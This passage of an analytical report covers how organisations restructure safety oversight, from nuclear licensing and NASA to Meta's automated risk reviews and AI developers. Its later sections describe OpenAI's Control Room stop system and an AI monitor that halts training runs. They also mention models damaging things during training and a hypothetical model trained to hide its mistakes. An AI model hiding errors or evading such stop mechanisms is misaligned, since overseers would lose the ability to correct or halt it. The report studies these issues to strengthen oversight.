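Incrementalism has three main components: searching close to one's present position, adapting repeatedly and drawing on many people's knowledge. Few people now defend it as a complete doctrine of policy-making, but Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, argues that these components are flourishing in fields such as computer science. Researchers have also used them to simulate how firms change.

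In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated firms that had to find a new combination of activities after their environment changed. The value of each activity depended on the firm's other activities. In a centralised firm, managers judged each change by its effect on the whole firm. A decentralised firm had two divisions, and each judged changes by its own results. A third kind started decentralised and later reintegrated.

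A small example with invented numbers shows how the firm that reintegrates can do best.

| Step | Division A's result | Division B's result | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A changes one practice | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B adapts to A's change | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| A changes a second practice | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Suppose every other single change from the starting point would also lower the total. The centralised firm stays at 10, because its managers reject a move to 8. In the decentralised firm, A makes the first change because it gains a point, and B's response takes the firm to 14. But A refuses the final change because it would lose a point. If the firm then reintegrates, its managers can make that change and reach 16.

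In Siggelkow and Levinthal's simulations, temporary decentralisation gave the best long-run performance when the two divisions' activities strongly affected each other. Without these effects, the divisions could have searched separately and reintegration would have added nothing. The firm also has to withstand worse results along the way, as in the second row of the table.

Nickerson and Zenger (2002), in *Being Efficiently Fickle*, argue that a firm may gain from switching structures even when its environment stays the same. A firm can choose only among a few distinct formal structures, though the best balance between central and local control may lie between them. Its informal organisation (people's habits, contacts and loyalties) adjusts slowly after each switch. A newly centralised firm therefore keeps many of its decentralised habits for a while and gets some of the benefits of both,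 and it can switch back when those habits fade.

Switching between structures is worthwhile only if the ideal lies between the available ones and each reorganisation takes fairly few resources. Habits must also change at a moderate speed. If they changed at once, the old habits would never overlap with the new structure, and if they never changed, a new formal structure would make little difference.

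Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the wind*, compared switching with *ambidexterity*, in which a firm tries to explore new ideas and exploit existing ones at the same time. In the business cases they examined, switching seemed to bring better long-run performance, while ambidexterity helped within each period. Researchers had already made these cases famous, so the cases may not represent ordinary firms.

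Neither theory models safety. In both, a firm can recover from a period of poor results, but in safety a fall from 10 to 8 might represent a fatal accident. The simulated firms can also see their results, whereas a weakened safety check may go unnoticed for years. A division that judges every change by its own results is much like the oil company's production units, which approved their own waivers.

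Nickerson and Zenger's point about habits is still useful for safety. After a reorganisation, engineers may keep consulting the specialists they consulted before. The new structure will then look safer in its first year than it is, because it still benefits from relationships that will end as people leave.

### How Britain controls nuclear reorganisations

British nuclear operators must treat a reorganisation as a possible hazard. Condition 36 of the site licence, quoted in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspectors' guide *LC 36*, requires the operator to have enough money and people to run the site safely and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

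The nuclear industry's own guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), argues that operators should take as much care over changes to their staff as over changes to safety equipment. An operator would not alter that equipment without first assessing the risk, and the same should apply to the people who design and run it. One of the guide's examples is the fatal 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where the company had moved key experts away from the plant without properly considering the consequences.

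The operator first draws up a *nuclear baseline*, a record of the structure, posts and skills it needs to manage nuclear safety. The baseline includes posts that affect safety only indirectly or after a delay. It should describe a fully capable organisation, not just the minimum needed to keep the plant running. ONR also tells inspectors to check that the people in these posts can realistically do the work, since some may be overloaded or inexperienced.

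Anyone proposing a change then compares it with the baseline and grades it. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives four illustrative categories.

| Category | Possible effect if the change goes badly | Example | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety, on and off the site | Outsourcing a safety function on a large scale | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
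| 2 | Significant reduction across much or all of the site | Large cut to a team with a safety role | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on agreeing first |
| 3 | Minor reduction in one plant or department | Small cut to a team | Can inspect the operator's register and ask to review the change |
| 4 | Little or none | Moving staff after a project ends | Same as category 3 |

The operator has to grade a change before taking any planned safeguards into account. Otherwise, a manager could promise good training, get a lower grade, and avoid the scrutiny that would have tested whether the training was good enough. A borderline change gets the higher grade. The operator should assume that a change can affect safety until someone shows that it cannot.

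The rule also covers the board and senior executives. One of ONR's examples of a harmful change is downgrading the head of safety to a post outside the board or executive team, which then loses a source of independent advice.

### One merger under these rules

Suppose a nuclear site has an independent safety team of twelve people who check the engineers' work. The chief executive wants to merge the team into an engineering department of sixty, cut two of the twelve posts, and take the head of safety off the executive team.

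A manager could propose these as three separate changes over a year, and the first two might each look like category 3. ONR calls splitting up a change in this way "salami slicing" and expects operators to prevent it. Together, the changes move important safety responsibilities and remove an independent voice from the executive team, so the operator would probably have to put them in category 2. A merger across several sites could reach category 1.

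The proposal might then go through these steps:

1. **Check the baseline.** The site discovers that one of the two posts to be cut belongs to its only specialist in fire analysis.
2. **Assess the risks.** The sponsor of the merger consults the safety team and the engineers who depend on it. They ask who will set the safety team's pay and whether an engineering manager will be able to overrule its findings. The sponsor also considers who might resign while the merger is under way.
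3. **Get an independent challenge.** A qualified person with no part in the merger checks the grading and the reasoning. The site's Nuclear Safety Committee may give advice. A senior manager who understands the consequences decides whether to endorse the proposal, and the site gives ONR its notice.
4. **Prepare.** Before anyone moves, the site trains a second fire analyst and gives the head of safety a written right to go directly to the board.
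5. **Move in stages.** The safety team joins the engineering department but keeps all twelve posts. For three months, the old reporting line continues alongside the new one.
6. **Stop and check.** The executive team looks at overtime, overdue safety reviews and resignations before deciding whether to cut any posts. If the backlog has grown, it can delay the next stage or move the team back.
7. **Review the result.** The site updates its baseline and checks whether the merger achieved its purpose.

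Overtime and overdue reviews are useful measures because they can reveal trouble before an accident happens. Accident rates change too slowly to be a good measure of a merger's effects, and a single site has too few accidents to judge by.

The assessment might also show that the merger is unnecessary. The Safety Directors Forum says organisations sometimes settle on a solution before working out what they want to achieve, so it recommends comparing several options. If the chief executive wants engineers to get safety advice earlier, she could move the team's desks into the engineering office without changing its reporting line.

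OpenAI moved its safety teams into research in July 2026 to get safety advice earlier. No licence condition like Britain's required it to justify the change beforehand and consider how to reverse it. Anyone reviewing the change under such a condition would probably have asked who would still look at biological, cyber and other risks together.

### Limits of the nuclear approach

The Forum admits that operators still do many assessments after the change has happened, because senior managers do not understand the process or their part in it. A late assessment can find problems, but by then the managers have committed to the new structure.

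According to the Forum, rushing a change can lead to poor design, but making it very slowly can leave staff overworked and anxious for months. Several changes in a row can also tire people enough to affect safety. The Forum therefore wants operators to approve minor changes quickly and review their combined effect later.

It is hard to test whether condition 36 prevents accidents, because every licensed site in Britain has to follow it and serious nuclear accidents are rare. The reasoning behind the rule is convincing, but the rule suits an industry whose plants run for decades. ONR accepts that companies building new plants may not get their structure right the first time, but it still wants to see their procedures for managing change working for about a year before it grants a licence.

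An AI developer might reorganise several times in that year. Giving a regulator 20 working days' notice of every change would be impractical, but grading changes by the harm they could do would still be useful. The developer could then move most staff freely and take more care when changing the few posts whose holders can refuse a training run or investigate an alarm.

### How the reorganisations turned out

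The table compares the main changes in five of the six cases. It omits Waymo, which has not published a comparable account of how its structure has changed.

| Change | Pace | Losses along the way | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's headquarters safety office after Challenger | Created within months | The post of Chief Engineer, which NASA later revived | Yes, but it never got the authority the inquiry had wanted |
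| NASA's technical authority after Columbia | New authority first, then a redesign | The separate corps of warrant holders | Independence from project funding lasted |
| British military support mergers, 1998–2007 | Several large mergers, with cost cuts | Senior engineering posts and specialists who worked across aircraft types | Largely, but the ministry added an independent regulator in 2010 |
| Britain's Military Aviation Authority | Created within six months of the Nimrod inquiry's report, with rules added over several years | Some clarity about who was responsible for airworthiness, which later revisions restored | Yes |
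| The FAA's present system of delegation to Boeing | New system in 2005, then more delegation task by task | Regular contact between the FAA and the engineers who represented it | Yes, but Congress restored some FAA control in 2020 |
| OpenAI's safety teams moved into research | Within a month | One team that tested for several severe risks | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Eight revisions in under three years | The promise to hold back without adequate safeguards | The policy continues without that promise |

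NASA's two reforms suggest that a new safety body needs independent funding and authority as well as a formal position in the organisation. The technical authorities had separate funding and the right to refuse concurrence, which the office created after Challenger lacked. The Starliner flight showed that these safeguards were still insufficient when nobody independent had decided who should investigate.

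The harmful reorganisations often removed people and working relationships but left formal responsibilities in place, so an organisation that checks only whether every duty has an owner will miss the loss. The leader of the Nimrod team still had airworthiness authority after the mergers, but fewer senior engineers were available to question him. The FAA was still responsible for certifying Boeing's aircraft, but it had lost contact with many of the people making findings on its behalf.

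Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody has approved as a whole. Each of the FAA's transfers of work on the MAX may have looked reasonable, but together they left the agency with little direct knowledge of a dangerous system. Anthropic's revisions are easier to follow because the company publishes each version, though readers still have to compare several documents to see how much the rules have changed.

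These comparisons cannot prove that one pace is safer. Many of the reforms followed fatal accidents, when leaders were also paying more attention to safety and often spending more on it. Serious accidents are rare, so almost any reform will appear to work for several years. The cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they are unlikely to include a quiet reorganisation that worked well.

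### Choosing the pace

A sweeping change makes most sense when the wrong person holds the power. The Shuttle's manager controlled both the schedule and the waivers, and a better waiver form would not have resolved that conflict. Dror's objection to small steps applies here because the existing arrangement was not a satisfactory starting point. Transferring only part of the power can even be dangerous if everyone wrongly assumes that the new safety office can stop a launch.

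Small steps are better when the right people already hold the authority and mistakes show up before they do much damage. Examples include the Military Aviation Authority's revisions to its duty-holder rules and the trial in which the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. Somebody should still regularly review the combined effect of such steps.

Often the current division of authority is dangerous, but the people who should take over are not ready. The organisation can then decide at once who will hold authority and transfer the work in stages. The Columbia board allowed for this by requiring only a detailed plan for the technical authority before the shuttle flew again. Britain likewise created its military aviation regulator first and issued the main rules on duty holders and risk afterwards.

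OpenAI could do something similar by putting its head of safety under a board committee straight away. It could then extend full safety reviews from its most dangerous training runs to the others as it trained more reviewers. Until each transfer was complete, everyone involved would need to know whose decision counted. The Starliner teams did not know this in the summer of 2024, even though nobody was reorganising them.

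The main danger of working in stages is that the later ones never happen. Each stage needs a deadline, and someone outside line management should be able to object publicly if the organisation misses it. NASA's reform after Challenger stalled this way. The agency had set up a new safety office, but safety staff still had no central funding when Columbia was lost.

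## Keeping safety decisions in step with rapid technical change

If an organisation reforms its safety structure in stages, the technology may change before the last stage is complete. Rapid change leaves people with more safety decisions to make, less time for each, and rules written for an earlier technology. The drone company from the first section would have all three problems if it began rewriting its landing software every month. Its reviewers might have to judge twelve releases a year instead of three, with at most a month for each. And 500 hours of windy test flying may be a good test of software that engineers wrote line by line, but a poor test of software that learns to land from data.

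### How a queue builds up

Suppose a company's safety board must approve every change to the flight software and spends an average of five days on each case. If a new case arrives every ten days on average, the board is busy only half the time. Teams still wait an average of ten days for an answer, because cases arrive unevenly and some come in while the board is working on another.

The simplest standard model of a queue gives the average time from submission to decision as:

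1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Here the capacity is 0.2 cases per day and the arrival rate is 0.1, which gives ten days. The model assumes that cases arrive at random moments, that most take a short time and a few take very long, and that the board handles them one at a time in order. It also assumes that both rates stay constant for a long period. If cases arrive as fast as the board can decide them, the queue grows without limit.

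| Situation | A case reaches the board every | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fast development | 6 days | 30 days |
| Fast development, board spends half as long on each case | 6 days | About 4 days |
| Fast development, 60% of cases delegated | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| Development slowed by a quarter from the fast rate | 8 days | About 13 days |

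Real boards meet on fixed days and take urgent cases first, so the exact figures matter less than how steeply the delay rises. Between the first two rows, the number of cases rises by two-thirds but the delay triples.

Halving the time spent on each case reduces delay the most and needs no reorganisation. It is also the most dangerous remedy, because the board still signs every approval and outsiders see no change. In the MIT simulation of NASA's technical authority, overloaded engineers cut corners in this way, which led to more incidents to investigate. Starting the review before the decision is due is a safer way to gain time, and Mark Chen hoped OpenAI's safety engineers would do this once they joined research.

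Delegating 60% of the cases makes the board faster than it was before development sped up, if those cases would have taken the board as long as the others. Suppose instead that the minor cases took two days each and the major ones nine and a half, which still averages five. After delegating the minor cases, the board would need about 26 days to decide a major one.

### Serious cases classed as minor

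Tiered review, in which minor cases get a lighter check, depends on sorting the cases correctly. At the faster rate, 60 cases arise in 360 days, and 36 of them are delegated to the software team. Suppose three of those 36 are dangerous changes misclassified as minor. If the board would approve a dangerous change 10% of the time and the team would approve it 50% of the time, delegation raises the expected number of these dangerous changes approved from 0.3 to 1.5 a year.

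Delegation can still be the right choice. Some of the 24 cases left with the board may be fixes for software already in use on aircraft, and deciding those three weeks sooner would avoid three weeks of flying with a known fault. The company has to weigh that benefit against roughly one extra dangerous approval a year.

Sorting changes into minor and major is unlikely to stay accurate if the people who want a quick answer do it. If the board takes a month to review a change, a team can save that month by calling its change minor. Boeing's staff had a similar incentive to present MCAS as nothing new. It helps to sort changes by facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether they affect the landing software, and to re-sort them whenever the design changes.

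Auditors can also check a random sample of the delegated cases, but a small sample will probably miss the dangerous changes. If they examine four of the 36 cases, they have about a 31% chance of picking at least one of the three dangerous changes. With twelve, the chance is about 72%. The software is already flying when the audit happens, so the audit protects people only if the company can withdraw the software quickly.

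### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has applied tiered review. It conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, mostly concerning privacy, harm to children and misinformation, according to Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product, as EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight* points out. Meta must therefore carry out more reviews when it changes its products more often.

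People used to carry out almost all of Meta's risk assessments, and a product team could not launch an update until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People could still review a project that involved new risks, but the product team would decide whether to ask them.

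EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a February 2025 report that Meta was considering removing its privacy teams' authority to delay launches. This would have left the teams with only an advisory role.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, called the reporting a mischaracterisation and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. A person reviews anything that the software flags or the rules do not cover.

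Sherman's account is compatible on most points with the internal documents Allyn and Bond saw, but the two differ on how an unusual case reaches a human reviewer. Sherman says the system sends it, whereas according to the documents the product team often decides whether to. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, subjects that are hard to call low-risk.

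Other critics objected to the AI itself. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that a model trained on Meta's past reviews will repeat the company's past approvals, including the bad ones, and cannot recognise a new kind of risk. They work for EPIC, a privacy campaign group that has long criticised Meta, and their claim about what AI can recognise is stronger than their evidence. The claim also applies less to a system that follows written rules. But such rules, like Waymo's simulated scenarios, cover only the dangers their writers thought of.

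The case for automation is strongest for repetitive work. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automatic flagging could reduce duplicated effort, provided people checked the system. If the company keeps its reviewers, they can spend less time on intake forms and more on hard cases.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Executives had reportedly grown frustrated that the team slowed product development. Meta said people would still review products with high or novel risks. Delegating minor cases frees time for serious ones only if the organisation keeps its reviewers. In the drone company's case, if managers halved the board's capacity after delegating 60% of its cases, the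 average time to a decision would go back up to 30 days.

In March 2026, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that the company's goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". In most reviews, he said, experts still check the AI's first pass for accuracy. He also said the system catches problems while engineers are still writing the code, which would be an improvement over a review just before launch. But he gave no figures for how often it misses a risk or classes a serious case as minor, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

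PYMNTS reports that senators have accused Meta of cutting staff who worked on the reviews the FTC requires. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to young users, in which Meta denied wrongdoing. The settlement provides for an independent auditor. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) describes an audit of youth-safety measures such as age checks and time limits, so the auditor will not necessarily examine how Meta sorts its cases.

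### Stop rules agreed in advance

Google's software engineers use an *error budget* to decide when releases must stop, without arguing about it each time. They set a target for how reliably a service should work, and the error budget is the amount of failure that target allows. With a target of 99.9%, a service may fail 0.1% of the time, which is 43.2 minutes in 30 days.

Suppose a release takes the service down for 30 minutes on day 3, and another takes it down for 15 minutes on day 12. The total is 45 minutes, so the team stops releasing new features. It can start again around day 33, when the first failure drops out of the 30-day window, if nothing else has gone wrong.

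Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out such a rule for an imaginary online game, with a four-week window. During a freeze, the team may still release security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the underlying cause. Any dispute over the calculation goes to the chief technology officer. The policy also covers miscategorised errors, so a team cannot avoid the reliability work because the records missed some failures.

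Freezing releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's figure. Google still regards a freeze as a last resort (Google Cloud, 2018). The rule's advantage is that product managers and reliability engineers accept it before either side knows whose release will cause trouble.

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, quickly visible and tolerable in small amounts. A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* explains that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, because each further gain costs much more and users notice it less. People can tolerate a game that is down for 43 minutes a month, but a drone company cannot accept a set number of deaths each month.

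Counting past disasters also gives almost no warning of rare ones. If each release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would have a 90% chance of making 100 releases without one. Its error budget would then look untouched, and Google's rule would allow releases to continue. Shuttle managers similarly concluded that flights could continue because earlier ones had shed foam and landed safely.

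A company can instead set limits on warning signs. The drone company might stop releases after a certain number of sideways landings, or when too many of them remain uninvestigated. Software should record the landings automatically, because staff have a reason not to report one if they know it will halt their own release.

A stop rule also needs a mechanism that works quickly. OpenAI now uses a system called Control Room for its automatic pauses, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing a response. Once someone stops the job, Control Room denies permission and the model stops responding within 35 seconds, a delay caused by permissions already stored in memory. Any job in which a model acts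 as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room fails or is attacked, frontier research models stop until it recovers.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job. Under OpenAI's August procedure, about an hour could pass between the first suspicious sign and that decision. Control Room sometimes shortens this step too, because the AI monitor watching a training run can order the stop itself. These details come from OpenAI, which also says it constantly checks whether anyone is running models outside the system.

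### Triggers and expiry dates

Faster approvals do not help if the board is applying an obsolete rule, so an organisation also needs a trigger for reviewing the rule. It can review its safeguards on fixed dates, or when tests show that the technology has reached a certain level.

A scheduled review happens even if nobody has noticed a change, but it can come too late. If a system's ability doubles every four months, it will nearly triple between six-monthly reviews. A review triggered by a rise in capability follows the technology more closely but depends on good tests. Helen Toner told WBOI that AI systems have become hard to test in a controlled way, partly because companies deliberately train them to persist when they meet an obstacle. If a weak test misses a rise in capability, no review is triggered and the old rule stays in force. Using both kinds of review, and acting on whichever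 comes first, covers some of the failures of each.

Expiry dates prompt people to review approvals that nobody would otherwise think to reopen. Thurgood's example policy included a date, about a year after its approval, for Google's engineers to revisit it. McKee and three co-authors propose expiry dates for AI agents, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but warn that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

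Renewals take reviewers' time. If the drone board's 24 major approvals a year each needed one renewal, and a renewal took as long as a new case, the average time to a decision would double from 7.5 days to 15. The board would then be tempted to renew every approval without checking it. Short expiry dates are best kept for approvals that could do serious harm if they stayed in force after the reasons for them no longer applied.

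### Slowing development

Slowing down is the most direct remedy. When the drone company cuts the flow of cases into the queue by a quarter, the average time to a decision falls by more than half, from 30 days to about 13. The board can still make every decision and spend as long on each as before.

A complete pause helps only if the organisation uses it to catch up, because otherwise the delayed work arrives all at once afterwards. OpenAI used its two-week training pause in August 2026 to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI therefore had less work to review and more capacity to review it.

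The main objection to slowing development is that rivals may keep going. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company could slow its development, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of them might refuse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on safety standards. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a mechanism to slow development. Such support makes a slowdown easier to start, but a company still has to decide what would trigger one and when it could end.

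### Named owners, tested stops and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, McKee and his co-authors ask each AI developer to explain publicly who inside the company can stop the work, who outside it can check a decision, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them. A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date and a number that others can verify. It must also describe a way of stopping the work that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened.

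Every important decision would have a named owner and a written record made before anyone acted on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. The public would see the owner's name and whether anybody had objected, but the objectors' names would stay confidential to protect junior staff. If a decision went badly, reviewers would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing. This should make owners less defensive than punishing every bad outcome would, although the paper accepts that people who face too much personal blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

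If OpenAI had kept such records, the executives who set aside their employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack would have had to write down their reasons. But this would have worked only if someone had recognised the executives' email reply as a safety decision. The paper therefore recommends that the records cover early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

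McKee and his co-authors also consider the number of stops a poor measure of control, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or careless preparation. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. This count is more informative, though a team could inflate it by leaving in an obvious flaw for the challenger to find.

One proposal for outside control is to place an independent supervisor inside each company, paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The supervisor could block the largest training runs, the release of the most capable models, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. Its proponents concede that a supervisor with these powers might not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

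One proposal is to publish two durations for each new generation of AI. The *time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The *time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand.

Suppose a developer builds three models one after another, in 300, 200 and 100 days, and each takes 120 days to check once it is ready. The third model will be ready on day 600, but the check of the second will end on day 620. If that check finds that the training method taught the second model to hide its mistakes, the developer will already have used the same method on the third. The paper calls such unfinished checks *review debt*.

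The clocks would show this trend before an accident did, but they would not show that a model was safe, because the length of a review does not indicate its quality. The point at which checking takes longer than building has no special significance either, since a company can hire a second review team and check two models at once. The paper acknowledges this and proposes that each developer publish a rule on what it must do before taking the next step, such as complete certain tests or resolve every serious incident.

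Companies could manipulate both clocks. A developer could start the building clock late by labelling the first months of training as research, stop the checking clock early by declaring a difficult question outside the review, or choose easy questions to begin with. Under the paper's safeguards, the supervisor would keep the clocks and the original timestamps, each stage of building would be timed separately, and an independent body would define what counts as a complete review. Until a supervisor exists, each company would run its own clocks and publish its definitions. These early figures would be more useful for following one company over time, provided its definitions stayed the same, than for comparing companies.

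Intervals measured once per generation could also miss what happens during training and testing, when OpenAI's models did their damage. The paper mentions another interval that would help here, the time between a warning sign and a proper assessment of it. Before the Hugging Face attack came to light, that interval at OpenAI was about two months. Waymo and the drone company could report the same interval for their releases. It is harder to manipulate when software records the first sign, though someone still has to decide later which sign counts as the first.

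None of this has been tried yet. The paper supports its design with examples from fifty older institutions, including football referees and bank supervisors, but presents them as illustrations, not evidence that the same rules would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. A company could publish its clocks and its list of decision owners without slowing down or revealing how its models work. Binding rules on when to stop would be harder to adopt, because the first company to accept them could fall behind its competitors. The paper therefore suggests that these rules take effect only after an agreed number of developers have signed.
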